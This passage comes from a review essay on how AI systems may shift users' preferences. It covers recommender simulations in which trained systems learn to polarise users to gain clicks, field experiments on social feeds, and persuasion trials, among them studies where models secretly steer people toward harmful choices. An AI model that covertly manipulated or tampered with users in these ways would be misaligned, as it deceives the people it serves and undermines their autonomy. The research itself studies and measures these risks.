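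The word "deliberately" is a problem here because a language model may omit the successes unintentionally, with the same effect on the teacher. Without that word, however, every answer becomes suspect, because every answer leaves something out. The encyclopedia notes that even accurate nutrition labels may steer people toward health and away from taste.

Defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is acceptable because some framing is unavoidable. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The example shows that unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate influence, but it does not settle how much information an assistant must include. One workable rule is that the assistant should not omit a fact that would probably change this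 user's decision. Under that rule, the omission would be wrong if the teacher would have gone ahead after seeing both figures, and harmless if she would have dropped the plan anyway. Some people will find this unsatisfactory because the assistant was equally presumptuous in both cases.

Requiring reasons may also exclude changes that seem acceptable. Graphic pictures of road accidents can stop a driver from texting without telling him anything new. The teacher might drop the tutoring company after picturing herself with other people's children every evening. A theorist can count such appeals to emotion as reasons, but must then still answer the original question of which appeals are manipulative.

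Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition explains why it matters whether the assistant warns the teacher about the omission. If it tells her that it is giving only the case against, she can look for the other side. Without the warning, she could still find the missing figure, but she has no reason to look for it.

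Influence can be open and still be interference. Guilt trips and nagging are obvious to their targets, and an assistant that brought up the teacher's children in every reply would be hiding nothing. Ashton and Franklin hold that someone can be manipulated while aware of it. Ammann's account therefore depends on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares a man who learns to love jazz by choosing to listen to it for weeks with a woman whose cult makes her love it through coercive persuasion. A recommender system that feeds someone jazz videos until he becomes obsessed falls between the two.

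A person can also reasonably commit to a change that she cannot stop halfway, such as when she enters a locked clinic to overcome an addiction. One could reply that she made the commitment freely, but that reply depends on what she permitted beforehand, so the power to resist cannot replace the test of meta-preferences.

### Limits on the course of change

*Constructive Alignment* combines several tests. Under its proposal, an assistant should aim at the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, which the paper calls meta-preferences although it specifies them itself. One is reflective endorsement, and another is inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's layers of preference. Inner coherence does not distinguish the two conversations, because tutoring happens mostly in the evenings, so dropping the company serves the teacher's overall goal in both.

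The third constraint, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast preferences may move. At each time *t*, it compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θ_*t*], E_π₀[θ_*t*])

Here θ_*t* is her preference state and *d* measures distance. The sum of Δ(*t*) must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a smaller limit. Both conversations move the teacher equally far, so the limits don't distinguish between them. Good advice can also exceed the limit on a single Δ(*t*). If the assistant tells her that her contract forbids private tutoring, for example, she should change her plan at once. A suitable baseline may solve this, and the paper allows comparison with a human tutor in education. A competent careers adviser would also have told her about the contract, so with the adviser as the baseline,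 the assistant's influence is small.

Epistemic integrity, the fourth constraint, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference should not be expected to grow. This does not always rule out the assistant's omission. Suppose the teacher begins by thinking that 80 in 100 tutoring companies double their founders' salaries, and the one-sided conversation leaves her thinking that 5 do. The true figure is 20, so her error has fallen from 60 to 15, and the assistant has met the constraint for that belief. The constraint would rule out the omission only if it also covered her false belief that she has heard both sides.

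The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, means that when the assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should favour actions that keep their options open instead of trying to win the argument. For example, it could suggest that the teacher take three pupils on Saturdays for a term before she resigns. She would learn whether she likes the work, and could still decide to stay or leave.

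The paper leaves the distance measure, the budgets and the baseline open, and says that its five constraints are not the only correct set. It also says that comparing an intervention with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Applying any of these tests to a real assistant takes more than a record of what the user wanted before and after. The teacher gives up the same plan in both conversations, so that record would not distinguish them, and even a full transcript would not reveal the missing figure to someone who did not already know it.

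## Recommender systems: simulations and field experiments

Companies that run recommender systems have long records of what users chose before and after a change in recommendations, which makes these systems a good place to study whether software changes its users' preferences. Some researchers have simulated preference changes, and others have altered what real people see. Their results seem at first to disagree.

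### How a recommender learns from clicks

A news site might start with a table of which readers clicked on which articles. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes collaborative filtering, a traditional method that predicts a reader's interest in an article from the behaviour of readers with similar records. Other systems train a classifier to estimate the probability of a click. If the estimate is 12 per cent for an article on baking and 5 per cent for one on parliament, the site puts the baking article first, and the reader's response becomes new training data.

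Clicks reveal little about why someone clicked. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The site has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

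Some companies rank articles using reinforcement learning instead of only by the chance of an immediate click. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the total of present and future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a click ten steps away counts about a third as much as a click now.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning improved performance on real platforms. The paper also explains why reinforcement learning could reward changing people's tastes. A platform may have more material for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A system trained to maximize clicks over time may therefore give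 up a few now to change someone's taste, as the music service does in the formal models.

### Hidden incentives to change the audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Some of this change may happen without anyone's tastes changing, as when a site's inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform audience. In other cases, repeated exposure to a topic makes a reader more interested in it, which does change what she wants. Researchers could not tell from a rise in the site's overall accuracy which of the two had occurred.

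Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system behaves as though it did not, for example because its training rewards only the next click. They used a simple game to test whether such incentives stay hidden. In each round, a program can cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one extra point in the next round. A program trained only on its present reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

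The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this selection, the programs often cooperated. Those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at the time of replacement, so they were more likely to be copied, even though no program was trained to look ahead. Without any selection, one standard learning algorithm also cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it was often cooperating when it received the reward from having cooperated before.

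This result matters for companies that think training for the next click avoids the problem. A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best monthly figures may be selecting for long-run influence in much the same way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. Selection among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Selection increased the shifts only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit this incentive.

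The simulation shows that changing the training method can make both kinds of shift larger while the measure of success stays the same. It cannot show that real readers change like this, because the researchers built the shifts into it. As a remedy, they proposed rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

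### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that learns to change individual users. They say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition excludes accidental effects on users, because the effect must have shaped the policy the system learned.

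In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule draws on a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

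The trained recommender followed the same pattern with all four partisan users. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her posts from the opposing side, which she rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed her posts from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It mostly showed the centrist user centrist posts, because the simulation offered no useful way to change him. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not included in the recommender's training.

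A rough calculation shows that this detour brings more clicks only if people are fairly easy to change. Showing the strong left user only left-wing posts without changing her gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose seven right-wing posts raised her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the limit. The recommender would then get an average of 0.7 clicks from those seven and about 17 from the remaining 23, or about 18 in all. If the seven posts raised her chance only to 45 per cent, the total would be about 11, fewer than the 12 it would get without changing her.

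Even in the actual simulation, tampering gained few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. A company could apparently have avoided tampering without losing many clicks, but training repeatedly led to the tampering policy.

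Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. In their simulation, all four terms refer to three probabilities of clicking, and nothing corresponds to a goal. They acknowledge that the simulation is far simpler than a real platform, and that it shows tampering can happen but not how it would look in practice.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

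Carroll and colleagues proposed that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method has three steps.

The company first trains a model on its records of which items it offered and which ones users chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a separate rule converts these preferences into the probability that she will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the choices people made. The model thus learns how preferences tend to change, although the company never observes them directly.

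The second step is to simulate the new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers her a list, and the model predicts her choice. The company adds the predicted choice to her history and repeats the process. Many such runs forecast how her preferences would change under a recommender she has never used.

In the third step, the company penalises shifts that go far from ones it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues tried two safe standards. One was the user's initial preferences, and the other was the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they used as a stand-in for having no recommender. The distance between the actual and the safe shift is

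*D* = Σ_*t* E[*r*(*x_t*, *u_t*) − *r*(*x_t*, *u_t*^safe)]

where *x_t* is the item she chooses at step *t*, *u_t* is her preferences at that step under the new recommender, *u_t*^safe is her preferences under the safe standard, and *r* is the value of the item according to those preferences. If she picks a video worth 9 to her as she now is, but worth only 2 to her as she would otherwise have been, that step adds 7 to the distance.

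The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, scored in three ways.

| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
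| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences users had by then. With the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, users would on balance have disliked what it led them to choose. The penalty reduced the distance between users' actual preferences and these hypothetical ones from 8.58 to 0.71, and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The recommender that looked only one choice ahead also shifted users' preferences, though less.

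These figures come from training on the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on its learned model, which was less accurate about harmful policies. For a long-run recommender trained on the learned model without a penalty, the three scores actually totalled 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a company using it would have made the right choice.

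Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a recommender optimizing for the long run would benefit from manipulating people. As the simulated users' preferences approached certain points, their choices became less random, which made them more rewarding to serve. The users also tended to adopt preferences that the available items could satisfy. Real preferences may not work like this, and the researchers say their definition of a preference describes momentary choices and is poorly suited to long-term ones. Random recommendations are also a questionable baseline, because they too shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

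### Experiments on real people

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. This is some evidence against the rule in the tampering simulation, since people saw more opposing material without becoming measurably more extreme. However, they also saw less from their own side, which could have offset a backlash.

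In another of the 2020 experiments, Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook and Instagram users' usual algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Between two weeks and three months after the start, they found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own political side than about the other. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports that Twitter users felt better about their own side and worse about the other just after reading posts selected by the platform's engagement-based algorithm than just after reading posts from a chronological feed. It is unclear whether such feelings last.

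Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested video recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations, so participants were not using their own accounts. In three of the experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just seen, while others had an even mix. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

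The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but Liu and colleagues found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Sessions lasted between 15 and 30 minutes, so this is weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing. Small effects may also have gone unnoticed. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the work, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) warned of practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. But the surveys could detect some influence, because the choice of starting video did affect political moderates.

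The clearest effect on attitudes comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to keep to the assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed.

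Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). An effect of this size would move a person from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
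|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities in common with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so they would have kept seeing these activists' posts if they had switched back. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts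 by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared two groups who had originally chosen different feeds, and those groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. The effect on opinions seems to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

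Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite a study of X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), which used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds and found that this influenced affective polarisation.

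### Why the simulations and experiments differ

The designers of a simulation decide how easily its users change. In the tampering simulation, 30 recommendations could nearly double a user's chance of clicking on posts from her own side. Seven weeks of X's algorithm had a much smaller effect on real people's opinions, and most of the other experiments found no measurable effect on attitudes.

In the simulations, a user's "preference" is her tendency to choose certain items, while the field experiments mostly measured political attitudes. Many adults have held these attitudes for years, and feeds are only one influence on them. Tastes in music or clothes may be easier to change, but these experiments did not measure them. The YouTube participants watched different videos when the recommendations changed, but this may reflect what the site offered them rather than a change in their tastes.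 The new accounts that X users followed are better evidence of a change in preference, though people can only follow accounts they come across.

None of the field experiments directly tested the central claim of the simulations, that a system may learn to change people because it gains by doing so. To test this, researchers would have to compare a recommender trained for long-run engagement with one trained for immediate clicks, and check whether the first moved people toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The X experiment instead compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one. X's algorithm promoted posts with far more likes and comments, and the conservative shift could be a by-product of that. People's opinions moved toward what the algorithm favoured, which is one of the conditions for drift, but there is no evidence that the platform gained from the shift or that anyone's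 goals changed.

Experiments on individual users can also miss effects on a whole platform. If politicians and journalists learn to write angrier posts because feeds are ranked by engagement, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too. Comparing them with people whose feeds are ranked by engagement would then understate the algorithm's effect.

### What carries over to a conversational assistant

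The argument about incentives applies most directly to AI assistants, and Krueger and colleagues extended it to any system trained on human feedback. Their selection experiment also identifies a second way, besides the retraining cycle in the formal models, that training on single replies can have long-run effects. A developer might release whichever version of an assistant keeps its users longest, which could favour a version that changes those users.

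The asymmetry on X suggests that researchers who study an assistant by taking it away could wrongly conclude that it never influenced its users. People who have used an assistant for a year might keep the sub-goals and shortlists they had already adopted, so losing it might not change their plans. Researchers would learn more by giving an assistant to people who had not used one and following them from the start.

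Most of the field experiments found no political effects, but this is much weaker evidence about assistants. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, whereas an assistant's whole reply may be about the decision a person is making. The person may also have no settled view on the subject of that decision. An experiment's failure to change opinions on gun control is therefore little evidence of whether an assistant would change the chemistry teacher's shortlist of jobs.

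A user can also tell an assistant what she is trying to do. The teacher can write that she wants free evenings, and can object when a suggestion would take them away. A recommender has to infer her goals from her clicks and cannot tell Alice from Bob, so users have a better chance of correcting an assistant. But an assistant can also write an argument for one reader and answer her objections, whereas a recommender only chooses among items that other people have made. Results from feeds may therefore understate an assistant's influence.

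The safe-shift method would need substantial changes to work for AI assistants. It depends on a rule for how people choose from a list, and such a rule is much harder to write for someone who can type anything. Random behaviour also cannot be the safe standard, because an assistant that replied at random would be useless. A developer might instead use a standard based on how the same person's plans would develop with a search engine, but would need records of people planning with search engines to train the model.

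## Persuasion trials: framing and selected information

An assistant can answer each person's particular objections, and researchers have run large randomised trials to measure how much this persuades people. They usually instruct a model to argue for a position they have chosen, then check whether participants have moved closer to it. Most of these trials measure agreement with a statement, which is not the same as adopting a goal.

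### How to read an effect in percentage points

In a typical trial, a participant first rates a statement such as "The government should tax sugary drinks more heavily" from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns her at random to one of two groups. In the treatment group, she exchanges messages for about ten minutes with a model instructed to persuade her. In the control group, she usually chats with a model about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again.

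Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40, and the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The control group's rise cannot have come from the argument, so the researchers subtract 42 from 52 and report an effect of 10 percentage points. The argument could have produced that average by moving everyone 10 points, or by moving one person in five 50 points and the rest not at all, so the figure is not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

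Percentage points mean something different when the outcome is an action. An increase of ten percentage points in petition signing means ten more signatures for every hundred people. When participants can give away part of a £1 bonus, the same increase means they gave 10 pence more on average.

### Evidence for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence can change beliefs that are thought to resist it. Each of the 2,190 participants told GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the model replied with evidence against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from a rating of 80 to 64, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed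 also fell. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could use the same method to talk people into conspiracy theories. Large changes in belief were more common with debunking than with promotion, and a later correction reversed the effect of promotion. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made promotion far less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies at all. Participants were not naturally better at resisting a misleading model than an informative one, so their protection came mainly from how developers had trained and instructed the model.

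### What makes a model persuasive

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could persuade people by tailoring its arguments to what it knew about them. In the trial, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. If a third of people moved toward a human opponent's view, about 48 per cent would move toward GPT-4's. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was 21.3 per cent, which could have been chance. But there were only 150 debates in each condition, and the uncertainty range for the 81.7 per cent figure is 26 to 161 per cent, so the trial gives little evidence of how much the personal information itself added.

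A much larger set of trials suggests that using personal information adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Personal information raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Model size mattered somewhat more, as a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more still. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

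The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. In these trials, selected information changed attitudes more than deliberate framing did.

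Hackenburg and colleagues explained the result by information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight styles of argument, they found that each extra claim went with a 0.3-point increase in the persuasive effect. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With those instructions, the share of claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. On those figures, a listener heard at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, with an effect of 15.9 points, nearly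 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model trying to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence. An instruction to be convincing may therefore be enough to make an assistant less accurate, even if nobody has told it to lie.

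### Champions, fundraisers and a slower model

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, also led experiments comparing models with skilled people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The models moved them by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional fundraisers and 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved participants by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours.

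The debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the model still had a larger effect.

The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of claims. The result is consistent with the earlier finding, as is the close match between the number of claims and persuasive effect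 among the human persuaders.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A chemistry teacher who asks an assistant about leaving her job may therefore feel well informed after a long, confident answer, whether or not its figures are right.

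### Votes, signatures and donations

Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The conversations shifted people's preferences between the candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai concluded that such models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when instructed to stay truthful.

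A voter can switch candidates without changing her political goals. For example, someone who wants cheaper energy may switch because the model has convinced her that the other candidate would provide it.

Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with a model that tried to persuade them raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

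The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling models to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Across strategies, the effects on attitudes and signing were almost uncorrelated. However, all eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The comparison was also between strategies, not individuals, so the people whose attitudes changed may still have been the ones who signed.

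In these experiments, the attitude changes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The model seems to have prompted the second group to act on a view they already held. Similarly, an assistant might get someone who has wanted to change careers for years to hand in her notice this week, without changing what she wants.

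The experiments with debaters also included a trial with real money. Eighteen fundraisers from a British company that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and detected no effect of either conversation on how much they gave.

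### Assistants with hidden aims

In all these trials the persuader openly argues for its position. Someone who asks an assistant for help with her own decision expects it to act in her interest, and may be less careful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied this situation in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Their 233 participants worked through made-up financial or emotional problems with an assistant. Each problem had one good answer and three harmful ones, such as buying more than the person needed or blaming oneself for a conflict.

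A third of the conditions used a neutral assistant that aimed to benefit the user. A second assistant secretly aimed to steer the user to a harmful answer, and the last had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the answers before and after the conversation.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful answer: financial | Moved to a harmful answer: emotional | Moved to the good answer: financial | Moved to the good answer: emotional |
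|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial moves, 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim. Both sets of figures show a large difference between the two assistants, 26 or 33 percentage points. The tactics made no difference to these rates, so a hidden aim alone was enough to raise them. On financial problems, 87 per cent of participants whose assistant had a hidden aim but no tactics still described it as helpful. Only 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them about it.

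Participants had nothing at stake in these problems, and people may take less care over an imaginary purchase than a real one. The scenarios also gave participants their goals. A participant who came to prefer the wrong product presumably still wanted a good one, but the assistant had led her to one that served that goal badly.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a similar approach on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or compared two invented food supplements. The model had a covert goal of moving them to one side. One version of its instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt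 or false urgency, while the other told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

The control group turned over cards with written arguments, which the researchers had also picked to favour one side. The trial therefore measured how much a conversation adds to selected information. Any effect of the cards alone would not show up in the comparison.

The results differed by subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards did, and more people agreed to sign a petition. They were not significantly more likely to donate.
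- On investments, both versions changed more people's allocations, and more people staked a small bonus on the fund mix they had settled on.
- On supplements, only the version with manipulative instructions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards. The other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. Neither led more people to spend their bonus on a trial pack.

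In the policy experiments, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use such techniques, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the covert goal. But the two versions changed people's opinions about equally often, and people changed their opinions less in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt. As in Sabour's trial, giving the model an aim mattered more than telling it to be manipulative. A developer who checks only for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss most of the influence.

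### Belief, attitude, choice and lasting aim

The trials measured different things, at different times after the conversation.

| Trial | What participants rated or did | Kind of change | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Rated how far they believed a theory | Belief | 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Rated agreement with a policy | Attitude | 1 month |
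| Lin and colleagues, elections | Rated candidates | Preference | Over a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signed, or gave money | One choice | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and fundraisers | Rated agreement, or gave up to £1 | Attitude, or one choice | About 10 months for attitudes, 4.5 for giving |
| Sabour and colleagues, hidden aims | Rated answers to made-up problems | Preference | Same session |
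| Akbulut and colleagues, hidden aims | Rated policies, funds or supplements, then made small commitments | Attitude or preference, and one choice | Same session |

None of these trials measured a lasting aim. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) came closest. Some participants named a real decision of their own, and the researchers turned it into a statement to argue about, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." If the teacher took part in that trial, her rating would record only whether she agreed that she should leave, not whether she resigned or still wanted free evenings from her next job.

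The follow-ups give some idea of how long attitudes stay changed. In the trials on 707 issues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. In the experiments with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect that kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month would be almost gone after ten months. The comparison is rough because the trials and models differ, but it suggests that whatever remains after the first weeks fades slowly.

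The small effect that remains could still matter to someone who talks to an assistant every day, if these effects add up across conversations. They might equally cancel out, or the person might get used to the assistant's arguments and discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying repeated conversations in future work.

### Told to persuade and paid to listen

The obvious objection to these trials is that they produce the persuasion they measure. The researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part. In the election trials, participants even knew that the model would try to change their minds. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and its users can stop whenever they want.

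The trials are usually defended as measuring what models can do, not what they ordinarily do. That defence is fair, but it also limits what the trials can show about drift. Researchers chose the position each model argued for, and in the election trials they chose the candidate at random. People moved toward the assigned position, which does not show whether they would move toward a model's own tendencies.

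There is some evidence that the instruction matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT or another person about how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither kind of advice changed the split. The fundraising trial, in which the model raised donations, used a different sum and charity, so the contrast is only suggestive.

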